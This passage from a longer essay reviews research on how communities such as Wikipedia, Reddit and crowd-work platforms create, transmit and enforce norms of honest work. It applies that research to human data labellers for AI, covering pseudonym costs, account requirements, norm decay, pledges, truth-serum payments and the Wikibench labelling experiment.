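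The average loss, whether 3% or 11%, falls on newcomers, whose payoff in their first period is slightly negative. Newcomers in the model stay anyway, but real ones can leave, as many on Wikipedia do after a revert, so the harm from distrusting them may be greater than the formula's estimate. A waiting period, such as the Serbian Wikipedia's three-month rule for voters, is a gentler form of dues because it makes a new name less useful without insulting newcomers.

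### One pseudonym each

A community could charge for names instead. If every name cost enough, nobody would cheat and start again under a new one, and members could trust newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out honest people with less money.

Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each community without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They explain the method with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to the community. Computers can do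 the same with encryption.

Other people may still join under ordinary names, but everyone has reason to distrust them, because an honest person could have got a certificate. Players with certificates are then in the same position as players who can't change names, so they can trust certified newcomers, and V rises back to 1. A determined cheat could still borrow a relative's identity, and an intermediary who watches when new pseudonyms appear might guess whose they are.

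Someone also has to decide how large a community each pseudonym covers. If a labeller used the same pseudonym at every data firm, they could take a good record from one firm to the next without revealing their name, but a record of an unfair dismissal would also go with them.

### Fixed names without a visible record

Labellers at data firms lack a record of their work that their peers can see, which is the other condition the model depends on. Without one, they can't adjust how much they trust a colleague according to how carefully that colleague works. Changing names is a smaller problem, because a firm that checks identities can refuse to rehire someone it has dismissed. On open marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, though, one person may well be running several accounts.

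Friedman and Resnick mention a separate result by Friedman for players who meet at random and know nothing about each other's past. In a large population with occasional mistakes, the best stable average is 0, which means no cooperation. In this theory, the public record therefore matters far more than the fixed name. With 5% turnover, adding a record raises the average from 0 to 0.974, and fixing the names as well adds 0.026.

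This result suggests that labellers who can't see each other's work have no selfish reason to uphold a norm among themselves, but it doesn't mean that all of them will be careless. Unlike the players in the model, labellers don't play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and most of the harm from a careless label falls on the AI company and its users, not on another labeller. The firm has a record of the labellers' work even if they don't, and can use it to enforce whatever it can check. The players in the model also care only about their own payoffs, whereas most people in the dice experiments gave up some money to be honest.

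### What requiring an account costs

Wikipedia has always let people edit without an account, although by some of its own counts up to 97% of vandalism comes from people who don't have one. Editors have repeatedly proposed making accounts compulsory. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia that began requiring them, comparing each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change and allowing for whether it was already growing or shrinking.

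On a typical wiki, the number of edits that somebody later reverted fell from 44 a week to 10, or by 77%. But the number of edits that nobody reverted also fell, from 617 to 409, or by 34%. So the wiki lost 242 edits a week, of which only 34 were bad, or about six acceptable edits for every bad one. (Hill and Shaw put the ratio at seven, which seems to count the bad edit as well.)

People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, even though the new requirement added almost no work for them and left them less vandalism to clean up. Hill and Shaw think that edits by outsiders, even poor ones, prompt regular editors to do more. The number of people making a first edit from an account seemed to rise by 22%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the largest wikis were left out.

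This is a quasi-experiment, because the change was sudden but the wikis weren't chosen at random. Their administrators had asked for the change or at least agreed to it, possibly because something else was going on at the time. The results also varied, and lasting edits increased on 50 of the wikis. An edit that nobody reverts isn't necessarily a good one, and eight weeks is too short to show whether accounts slowly improve a community's manners. But in an unpublished study, the Wikimedia Foundation only *asked* people to register and found a similar drop of 25–30% in overall productivity.

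Accounts on these wikis were still free, and their owners could abandon them at any time. The study therefore measures what a community loses by requiring accounts, but not what it would gain from lasting identities. A data firm has little to lose from requiring accounts, because it has no casual contributors who might correct a label and leave.

### A false norm in a dark room

In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. People disagree about how far, and their estimates are easily swayed by what others say. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to test whether a false belief could outlast the people who introduced it. They planted accomplices who claimed the light had moved 15 or 16 inches, when people left to themselves said about 4. After each round, a newcomer replaced one member of the group, and eventually all the accomplices were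 gone. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that traces of the exaggeration lasted for another four or five rounds before the estimates returned to normal.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that this norm had died out because it was too far-fetched. They called a norm more arbitrary the further it was from what people would settle on by themselves. They started each group with three accomplices and one genuine participant and replaced one person per round, as before. Some groups got a moderately arbitrary norm of 9–15 inches and others a very arbitrary one of 15–21 inches. The table shows the share of all estimates that fell within the planted range after the last accomplice left.

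| Round without accomplices | Planted norm of 9–15 inches | Planted norm of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room by the fourth round had ever heard an accomplice. The very arbitrary norm had almost disappeared by then, but in the groups with the moderate norm, nearly three-quarters of the estimates still followed it. In the eighth round, the median estimate in those groups was still 7.5 inches, compared with 4.5 inches in groups that had never had an accomplice.

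Jacobs and Campbell thought such norms decay because each newcomer gives an estimate slightly closer to what they see for themselves than the estimates they hear. If each newcomer learned only from the previous one and closed a tenth of the gap between what they heard and what they saw, about a third of the original gap would be left after ten newcomers.

A related experiment suggests that an arbitrary norm can last as long as it is easy to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe how Weick and Gilfillan asked groups of three to name numbers that added up to a target, without talking to each other. The researchers taught some groups an easy method and others a difficult one, then replaced the members one at a time. By the fourth generation, the groups taught the difficult method had switched to something easier. The groups taught the easy method kept it for all 11 generations, although other methods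 would have been just as easy.

Checking a claim before rewarding it is closer to the difficult method. Under a tight time target, labellers left to themselves would probably settle on skimming, and each new arrival would have a reason to check a little less than the last. Longer time limits might do more to preserve the norm than a better training session, because they change the habits newcomers drift towards.

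MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups for each condition, and the participants, all schoolboys, had nothing at stake. They also may not have been following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since they could have treated the other estimates as evidence about the light without expecting anyone to disapprove of a different answer. But some labelling questions are much like the light in the dark room. A labeller can't look up whether a chatbot's reply is "appropriately warm", so a few early reviewers with unusual taste could influence the answers long after they had left.

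### What newcomers are told

In the dark room, newcomers had to pick up the norm by listening to the others' estimates. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (2004), Baum, Richerson and colleagues let people explain things to each other. Groups of four students solved word puzzles for money, and a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member every 12 minutes. Before each puzzle, the group had to agree on a colour. Red puzzles paid each member 10 cents, while blue ones paid 25 cents but made the group wait before choosing again.

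A puzzle took about a minute, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, but only about 6 with a three-minute wait. The groups had to discover this for themselves. When the wait was three minutes, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, and they mostly kept to it as members came and went. When the wait was one minute, earnings varied too much from puzzle to puzzle for anyone to notice blue's small advantage, and no strong tradition formed.

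Every group instructed its newcomers, usually as soon as they arrived. Most instructions were accurate, and members rarely gave orders without an explanation, such as "Just choose red". But about 10% of what members told newcomers was false in groups with a two- or three-minute wait, compared with 4% in groups with a one-minute wait, where traditions were weaker. In the groups with longer waits, for example, some newcomers were told that the wait lasted five minutes. Baum and colleagues suggest that people may exaggerate to get a newcomer to comply faster, though they didn't test this.

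The members had a strong reason to teach, because nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed on a colour. Wikipedia editors who share an article with a newcomer have a similar but weaker reason, since they will have to accept the newcomer's edits or repair them. A labeller, by contrast, loses nothing if a new colleague never learns to check sources.

Explanations may also preserve a norm better than examples do. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which pairs of players earned money only if both chose the same option, though each player earned more from a different one. Some pairs could see all of earlier pairs' choices and earnings, and others got advice from the pair before them. Conventions lasted for long periods when players got advice, but choices kept fluctuating when they saw only the record. If the same is true of Wikipedia, newcomers learn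 less from an article's history than from the policy pages and people who tell them why an edit was wrong.

In another study that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, Lynne Zucker repeated the dark-room experiment but stressed to participants that they belonged to an organisation, and they passed on the planted norm more faithfully. Many labellers don't know which company they work for, which probably makes it harder for them to feel that its standards are theirs.

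People can also create a norm by accident while passing on information. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), participants read that purple berries are poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks. The information then passed through four generations of participants, and new norms emerged, although the original text had only warned of a danger. A data firm's practical tip, such as keeping ratings brief, could likewise become a rule that nobody at the firm wrote.

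### Who leaves and who stays

Turnover on Wikipedia is very high. According to *MoodBar* (2014), about 40% of editors who made their tenth edit in 2004 were still editing a year later, compared with about 10% of those who made it in 2009. These figures exclude everyone who stopped before their tenth edit.

Crowd workers may not leave any faster than Wikipedia editors. Neil Stewart and colleagues estimated in 2015 that half of the Mechanical Turk workers whom an academic laboratory could reach left within about seven months. In 2018, Djellel Difallah and colleagues estimated that it took 12–18 months for half to leave. At those rates, between 30% and 63% would remain after a year. The comparison favors crowd workers, because the Wikipedia figures follow newcomers, who are the most likely to leave, while the Mechanical Turk figures include people who had already stayed for a long time. Data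 firms rarely publish such figures, but their projects often last only weeks or months.

How the departures are spread matters a great deal. In a community of 100 people where 60 leave and 60 join each year, only about 6 of the original 100 will remain after three years if everyone is equally likely to leave. If 30 of them never leave and all the departures come from the other 70, at least 30 will remain. The turnover rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a newcomer can always find someone who remembers why the community does things as it does.

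Wikipedia is much closer to the second case. *When expertise gone missing* (2021) contrasts the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute with the several tens of thousands on whom the encyclopedia's upkeep depends. Qin, Greene and Cunningham (2014), in *A Latent Space Analysis of Editor Lifecycles in Wikipedia*, found that long-term editors typically start with one or two kinds of page and gradually branch out, while short-term editors scatter their work across different kinds from the start. The editors who stay are therefore likely to end up working on talk and policy pages as well as articles, which puts them in a good position to pass on norms.

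A community can add to this core by persuading more newcomers to stay, though the effects tend to be small. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jana Gallus on the German Wikipedia, in which a symbolic award raised the share of newcomers active the next month from 35% to 42%. The difference lasted through the following year. MoodBar, a feature that let newcomers report how their editing was going and get replies from experienced editors, also helped slightly.

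Wikipedia's editors also state their norms on policy pages, argue for them in essays, and record the reasons for particular decisions in archived discussions. The norms therefore don't have to pass by word of mouth from one generation of editors to the next, losing a little each time. The most central rules from before 2004 are still in place, although most of the editors from that time have left.

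However, writing preserves a norm's wording better than its meaning. The neutrality policy kept its name but changed in meaning, and the Croatian Wikipedia's written principles didn't prevent its capture. A core of long-term members protects a norm only while they believe in it, and a written rule needs people who can tell newcomers how to apply it.

In all the small-group experiments, most of the group stayed each time someone left. But a data firm's project can end for everybody on the same day, leaving nobody to teach the people on the next one. Even when the same people come back, they may have lost the place where they shared what they knew, as Mercor's labellers did when the firm restarted its project for Meta.

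## Have honesty and fairness norms been created on purpose?

A data firm whose projects keep ending would have to create its norms deliberately, perhaps many times over. Nobody seems to have tried this with labellers in a controlled experiment, but experiments on Wikipedia editors, Reddit users, schoolchildren and online workers provide some evidence about whether it could succeed.

Changing how people behave doesn't necessarily create a norm. If software reminds editors to cite a source, more of them may do so, but they may stop when the reminder is removed, or continue out of habit without expecting sources from each other.

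### Asking for a source

The Wikimedia Foundation has built a feature called Reference Check into one of Wikipedia's editing tools. If someone adds more than 50 characters of text to an article without a source and clicks to publish, the feature prompts them to add one. They can decline and give a reason.

*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports a trial on 11 Wikipedias, including the French, Spanish and Japanese editions, from 18 February to 4 April 2024. The trial covered unregistered editors and those with 100 or fewer edits, and a randomly selected half of them could get the Reference Check message. In that half, 42.4% of edits that added new text included a new source and were not reverted within 48 hours, compared with 19% in the other half.

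Some people gave up instead of looking for a source. Those who saw the message were 10% less likely to finish publishing their edit, and 24% less likely on phones. The group with the feature published about 800 fewer additions than the group without it, but about 2,200 more that had a source and were kept. That is probably a good trade-off for an encyclopedia, though nobody can judge the quality of edits that were never published.

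The English edition ran its own trial in November and December 2025. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*, the share of additions with a new source rose from 56% to 68%, and from 22% to 48% on phones. Edits where the message appeared were also reverted less often, but in the strictest analysis the difference could have been due to chance.

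These trials are the best evidence that an organisation can deliberately get strangers to do part of what the verifiability policy requires. That part, citing a source, is the easier one, because the software doesn't check whether the source supports the claim. It would have accepted the irrelevant French and German works cited in the AI-written beetle article.

The trials don't show that anyone learned a norm. The Foundation planned to measure whether people came back and cited sources in later edits, but its summary of the English results has no figure for this. Neisler found that people who had seen the message and saved their edit were 16% more likely to return in their second month and make an edit that survived. But the message had already put off some less determined editors, so those who saved their edit may have been more likely to return anyway. Even if editors cited sources later,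 this would be little evidence that they had learned the norm while the message was still prompting them. To test that, the Foundation would have to switch the message off for some of these editors and see whether they still cited sources.

A similar feature for neutrality, Tone Check, asks new editors to reconsider wording that a program classes as promotional or otherwise slanted. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* describes a trial that began on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions in September 2025. In early results, other editors reverted 24.7% of the edits that had triggered several warnings, compared with 13.8% of those that had triggered one. This probably means that the program can find bad writing, since text with more slanted phrases tends to be worse, but it doesn't mean that the warnings improved the edits.

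### Posting the rules

Wikipedia's prompts appear while someone is editing, but a community can also state its rules before anyone takes part. J. Nathan Matias tested this in 2016 on r/science, a Reddit forum with about 13 million subscribers. For about a month, software placed a notice of the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. He reported the results in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation through Social Norms* (2019), which covers 2,190 discussions.

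The notice raised the share of newcomers' comments that complied with the rules by just over 8 percentage points. It also raised the number of newcomers who commented by 70% on average, perhaps because people expected less abuse in a discussion with visible rules. More newcomers can mean more work for moderators, even if a smaller share of them break the rules. For example, if 100 newcomers commented without the notice and 50 of them broke the rules, then with the notice 170 would comment and about 71 would break the rules.

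Matias counted a comment as compliant if moderators left it up. The moderators could also see the notice, so it might have affected what they removed as well as what people wrote. He also measured behaviour in the discussions where the notice appeared, and someone who behaved well there may have behaved differently the following week in a discussion without it.

The notice probably worked in part by telling newcomers what other people expected, which labellers often don't know. A data firm could similarly show above each task how many of the last 1,000 ratings came with a checked source. This would help only if the true number was reasonably high, because careful labellers who saw a figure like 4% would learn that almost nobody else checks sources.

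### Welcomes and lessons

Editors have usually tried to get newcomers to adopt Wikipedia's norms by teaching them or making them feel welcome. According to a paper that The Signpost reviewed in 2024, researchers had run controlled experiments on only two of the methods proposed for keeping newcomers on the English edition. These were a tutorial called the Wikipedia Adventure and a help forum called the Teahouse.

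The Wikipedia Adventure is a game in which new editors complete "missions" on citing sources, writing neutrally and talking to other editors, and get a badge on their user page for each one. Players said they enjoyed it and found it useful. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes a trial with 1,967 new editors whose first edits looked well meant. The researchers invited 1,751 of them to play, and 386 completed at least part of the game. Over six months, neither the invitation nor playing the game had a significant effect on how much people edited, how often they used talk pages or how long their text survived.

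Only 216 people got no invitation, and only 22% of those invited played. If the game had made its players edit 20% more, the average among everyone invited would have risen by only about 4%, and a difference that small could easily go undetected with such a small comparison group. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. It also shows that players' praise for a course is poor evidence that it changed what they do, so a data firm that judges its training by a satisfaction survey could be misled.

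At the Teahouse, experienced editors give friendly answers to newcomers' questions. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes a trial in which a bot invited 11,674 new editors and left out 3,092 others at random. Those invited were over 10% more likely to make at least one edit three to four weeks after registering, and to make at least five edits between two and six months after. Both results only just passed the usual test of significance, which a chance difference will pass one time in 20. The researchers had planned six comparisons. If the six were independent and there were no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass is about 26%.

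After the researchers collected more data, Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, concluded that the invitation helped both very active and less active newcomers to stay, in the short and the long term. But Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, summarises a much larger experiment with a similar approach, which Matias and colleagues ran with 57,084 new accounts on the French Wikipedia. Ready-made welcome messages had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or how much time they spent editing. Adding an offer of personal help made no difference. Matias and colleagues suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive, though they noted that the Teahouse invitation was a slightly different treatment.

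Bayer reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's new homepage for newcomers apparently didn't persuade more of them to stay, but the Foundation found that adding suggested editing tasks to the page did.

The wording of a rejection may matter too. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic* reports an experiment with the prewritten warnings that new editors get after a revert. Messages worked much better for several kinds of newcomer when the sender gave a name and took responsibility for the decision (for example, "I removed your edit" instead of "your edit has been removed"). Data firms could easily copy this change.

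Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people stayed, not whether they worked honestly. A newcomer who stays has more time to learn the norms, but a community can also keep people by not enforcing any norms.

### Awards

Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, tested how recognition affects the output of editors who are already highly productive. From the most productive 1% of active editors on the English Wikipedia, they sampled 200 who had never received a barnstar and gave one to 100 of them at random. After 90 days, the typical recipient's running total of article edits was 2.94 times their total for the month before the experiment, compared with 2.21 times for the others. They report this as a 60% increase, which is correct if the running totals include the month before the award. If the totals count only later edits,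 the increase is 33%.

Other editors gave further barnstars to 12 of the recipients, but to only two people in the comparison group. The 12 had not been more productive than the other recipients. Receiving one barnstar seems to have led to more, even though the first recipients were chosen at random. Prestige on Wikipedia can therefore grow without any difference in merit, as the findings of Hergueux and colleagues also suggest.

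Jana Gallus tested a more official award for newcomers to the German Wikipedia in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017). A group of respected editors lent their names to the award, and a public page listed the winners' pseudonyms. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, then chose 150 of the remaining newcomers at random. The award kept about one extra newcomer active the next month for every 14 who received it. The share still editing articles rose less, from 32% without the award to 36% with it. Winners were also more willing to take on coordination and maintenance, which Gallus interprets as a sign that they had begun to see themselves as community members.

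That last effect is promising, because people who feel they belong to a group have more reason to care what it expects. It also happened under pseudonyms, with no money or career benefit. But both experiments gave awards at random and then counted activity. Neither rewarded people for checking sources or defending someone else's good work, as Coleman's account of enforcement would require.

### When people chase the reward

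An award can tempt people to cheat if they know the threshold for earning it, but not if it comes as a surprise. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, gives members points and privileges at certain milestones. Chambers (2024), in *Nonmonetary Reward Systems, Counterproductive Behavior, and Responses to Sanctions*, used the site's confidential suspension records to follow members from week to week and found that they were more likely to be suspended for misconduct when they were close to a milestone.

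Nobody assigned members to be near a milestone, so the link may have another cause. Members also contributed more around the time of their suspensions, and someone who posts more has more chances to break a rule and get caught. Chambers thinks the extra contributions may partly make up for the misconduct and, on balance, supports such reward systems. Suspended members contributed less afterwards, which is a drawback of punishing them.

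For a data firm, the risk depends on what the threshold measures. Suppose labellers who reach 95% agreement with reviewers get a "gold" badge and first choice of tasks. Someone just short of the threshold, at 94.8%, has a strong reason to guess what the reviewers want, because an honest disagreement could keep them from getting the badge. Occasional awards based on a close reading of someone's work would create less of this pressure, although labellers would soon try to work out what the readers liked.

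### Pledges

Asking people to promise honesty costs almost nothing. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues ran the largest test of such promises, published as *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2025). They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States through the research marketplace Prolific to play a game in which they could earn more by evading a tax. Before playing, most participants took one of 21 pledges that a group of 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while the rest took none.

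Ten of the 21 pledges significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, and neither experts nor the public could predict which pledges would work best. A firm that wrote its own pledge would therefore have to test it.

In a smaller experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues, which used coin flips, some workers first swore an oath to tell the truth. The oath reduced the share who told big lies by about 27%, but it had no effect on how many answered too fast to have flipped the coin. Labellers may likewise not feel that a promise to be truthful covers clicking without reading. A pledge to read both answers in full might work better, but neither experiment tested one.

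Each experiment took place in a single sitting. Someone who signs a pledge before every task may take it seriously at the start of the day but just click through it by the hundredth task. The participants also made their pledges to the researchers, not to each other, so they had no reason to feel let down if another participant lied.

### Paying for sincere answers

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared more than a dozen ways of motivating people who do work much like a labeller's. About 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about the content of a website. Some got messages that appealed to norms, trust or solidarity, while others got financial incentives. Most of these methods, including the appeals to norms, did little to improve accuracy.

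Two financial schemes worked better, and both made workers think about how others would answer. One penalised workers who disagreed with the rest. The other was based on the "Bayesian truth serum", a method Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so it can encourage honesty even when nobody knows the right answer.

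Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The main part of the score is

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / typical predicted share)

The typical prediction is a geometric mean, which here is close to the ordinary average. A separate payment for accurate predictions gives people a reason to predict honestly.

Suppose labellers are checking a chatbot's answers for false claims, and half of the answers contain one. 40% of labellers notice a problem when there is a false claim, and 10% think they see one when there isn't. A labeller who sees a problem can work out that there is an 80% chance the answer contains a false claim, and so expects 34% of the others to see a problem too (80% of 40%, plus 20% of 10%). By the same reasoning, a labeller who sees no problem thinks there is a 40% chance that they have missed a false claim,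 and expects 22% of the others to see a problem.

If the firm paid for agreement, the labeller who saw a problem should keep quiet about it, since about two-thirds of the others will report that the answer is fine. The truth serum reverses this. When there really is a false claim, 40% report a problem but the typical prediction is only 26%, so those who reported it get a positive score despite being outvoted. These are all the possible scores:

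| What the labeller reports | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | 0.424 | −0.832 |
| No problem | −0.196 | 0.160 |

A labeller who sees a problem expects to score 0.8 × 0.424 − 0.2 × 0.832, or about 0.17, by reporting it and −0.12 by hiding it. One who sees no problem expects about 0.02 by saying so and −0.33 by reporting one anyway. Honesty earns the higher expected score in both cases, provided that the other labellers are honest too. This is because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so each labeller has reason to think that their own view will be more common than the average prediction.

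The method rewards labellers for reporting what they noticed, but gives them much less incentive to read carefully. In this example, a labeller who never reads the answers and always reports "no problem" averages −0.02 points, while an honest reader averages 0.06. If the firm paid $1 a point, reading carefully would earn a labeller about 7 cents more per answer, which pays for about 18 seconds of work at $15 an hour.

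It can also fail if labellers cooperate. If they all report "no problem" and predict that everyone will, they each score zero, which is slightly less than honest readers get, but they avoid having to read the answers. The calculation also needs many people per question, but data firms often collect only a few labels for each pair of answers. With five labellers, one person changing their answer moves the actual share by 20 percentage points. Later researchers have designed versions for small groups, but these rely on stronger assumptions about what people believe.

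Experts are also a problem for the theory, because it assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they notice. A chemist who spots an error that hardly anyone else could find knows that few others will report it, and may do better by reporting that the answer is fine. When nearly everyone sincerely believes a confidently stated falsehood, the truth serum pays them for being sincere but does not correct the falsehood.

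The workers in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment probably did not follow any of this mathematics. Thinking about what others would say may simply have made them read more carefully. If so, a firm could get some of the benefit by asking labellers to predict each other's answers, without paying by the formula.

### How many people does it take?

Everything described so far acts on individuals. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues studied how groups change their minds by trying to overturn conventions the groups had just formed. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Soon everyone in a group was using the same name.

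The researchers then introduced accomplices who always used a different name. Groups kept the old name when accomplices made up less than about 25% of the members. At 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra accomplice seems to have changed the outcome.

A simple model shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose people use whichever name they met more often in their last 12 encounters. If 15% of the group always use the new name, someone has about a 0.07% chance of meeting it at least seven times out of 12. If 25% do, the chance is 1.4%, about 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

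By this figure, ten committed people could change a convention in a team of 40 labellers. But adopting a name takes no effort, and everyone in the experiment wanted to match their partner. Checking a claim takes time, and a labeller who skims is no worse off when a colleague checks. A committed minority of labellers might also work carefully for months without anyone noticing. The experiment also doesn't show whether the new convention would have survived without the accomplices, because they stayed to the end. In the dark-room experiments, the exaggerated estimates survived for several generations without them.

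Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow came closer to creating a norm that requires some sacrifice. In *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), they studied 56 middle schools in New Jersey with about 24,000 pupils. In half the schools, chosen at random, they invited a small group of pupils to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. These pupils designed their own campaigns, put up posters with their names and photographs, and gave wristbands to pupils they saw being friendly or calming a dispute. Over the school year, staff in these schools recorded about 30% fewer disciplinary incidents involving conflict than staff in the others. The effect was larger where the group happened to include more of the pupils who got the most attention from others.

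Here people did reward each other for following a standard, and pupils outside the chosen group changed their behaviour. But adults met the chosen pupils regularly throughout the year, and the main results cover only that year, so we don't know whether any of this carried over to the next year's pupils. Unlike most labellers, pupils also see each other every day for years.

### Did any of them leave a norm behind?

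The table sorts these experiments by whether anyone enforced the new standard on others. "Not tested" means the researchers measured only people's own behavior, not whether they came to expect or demand the same of others.

| Treatment | Participants | Measured over | Effect on behaviour | Did peers enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment present throughout** | | | | |
| Request for a source, 11 Wikipedias | New and unregistered editors | Nearly 7 weeks | Additions with a surviving source rose from 19% to 42% | Not tested |
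| Request for a source, English Wikipedia | New and unregistered editors | 1 month | Additions with a new source rose from 56% to 68% | Not tested |
| Posted rules, r/science | Newcomers in 2,190 discussions | About 1 month | Compliance rose by just over 8 points | Not tested |
| Incentives for raters | About 2,000 online workers | One task | Two schemes improved accuracy, most did little | Not tested |
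| Committed minority | 194 people in ten groups | One session | Convention changed at about 25% | Only by failing to match |
| Pupils' campaign against conflict | 56 schools | One school year | About 30% fewer incidents | Yes, while the programme ran |
| **Treatment given once, or at the start** | | | | |
| Honesty pledges | 21,506 online participants | One session | Ten of 21 raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 points | Not tested |
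| Wikipedia Adventure | 1,967 new editors | 6 months | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Welcome messages, French Wikipedia | 57,084 new accounts | 1 week for retention | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Teahouse invitation | 14,766 new editors in the first round | Up to 6 months | Over 10% more likely to stay, on two measures | Not tested |
| Barnstars | 200 prolific editors | 90 days | 33% or 60% more edits | Not tested |
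| Newcomer award, German Wikipedia | 4,007 newcomers | 1 year | Active the next month rose from 35% to 42% | Not tested |

Of these 12 experiments, only the one in schools had people upholding a new standard among themselves, and it didn't test whether they continued after the organisers left. None created a norm of honest work that strangers then enforced on one another. Most of the researchers weren't looking for one, so this is more a lack of evidence than a record of failed attempts. Wikibench, a tool for labelling data through discussion, doesn't provide that evidence, because the Wikipedia editors who tried it already shared norms.

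## Could AI data labelling be governed by community norms?

Wikibench is the closest anyone has come to letting a community run its own data labelling, and it shows how people who already share norms use their control over the labels.

### A week of Wikibench

Wikipedia uses AI models to find edits that damage articles. One of them, ORES, was trained on labels that editors gave on a separate website, Wikilabels. Wikilabels assigned each edit to a single editor, who saw nobody else's labels. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, an alternative that works more like Wikipedia.

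In Wikibench, an editor who is already checking a change to an article also records whether it damages the article and whether its author meant well. Only that editor can alter those answers. Each edit also has a shared label, which starts as the first person's answer. Any other participant can change it, and votes aren't counted. If an editor's answer differs from the shared label, a message invites them to discuss it on a talk page.

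Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week in 2023. The researchers offered each of them $150, which some declined, and asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days. Everyone gave more labels than required, and half gave more than three times the required number. They labelled 757 edits in total, and 57% of these got labels from at least two people.

The editors also changed the rules. Early in the week, two of them disagreed about an edit that added more links to a paragraph already full of them. One thought the links made the text harder to read, and the other thought this wasn't really damage. They took the argument to a general discussion page, and the group rewrote the definition of a damaging edit. Under the new definition, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging, and labellers shouldn't compare it with what its author could have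 done instead. The group also excluded edits that administrators had hidden from the public, and added a warning that bad edits were over-represented in the data.

To check the results, Kuo and colleagues had the participants use Wikibench to label 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without knowing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels. But Wikilabels had relied on one person per edit, so part of the improvement may have come from having several people label each edit rather than from letting them discuss it. The check may also have favoured Wikibench because the five editors reached their conclusions by discussion, which Wikibench is built around.

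The labels made a practical difference when the researchers used them to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, a newer model meant to replace it. ORES did better, although Revert-Risk's developers had found the newer model better in almost every case. ORES had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84, and Revert-Risk had 0.79. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

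The developers had tested how well the models predicted which edits people would later revert, but people also revert good edits. In one case, a vandal kept reverting an editor who was removing the vandalism. Revert-Risk correctly flagged the editor's repair as likely to be reverted, but this didn't help find vandals. However, ORES had learned from editors' explicit labels and Revert-Risk from reverts, so each model did better on the kind of data it had learned from. The comparison shows that the choice of whose judgment to use can reverse the ranking of two models.

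The study lasted a week, which is too short for a norm to decay or for anyone to take control. All 12 participants already patrolled Wikipedia for bad edits, and one had made about 48,000 edits. They knew how to discuss a disagreement, and one said the process felt familiar because "I know how discussions work on Wikipedia". Labellers newly hired by a data firm would have to learn all of this.

### Volunteers who label for AI

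A newer project, *WikiAnnotate* (Sage (Wiki Ed), 2026), pays people who already work under Wikipedia's norms. It invited editors with at least 1,000 edits to rate articles for $21 per batch of five. A batch should take 30 to 60 minutes, so the pay is between $21 and $42 an hour. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, wants to use the ratings to build tools that can tell good articles from AI imitations. Comparing these ratings with unpaid ones could show whether pay makes experienced editors more or less careful.

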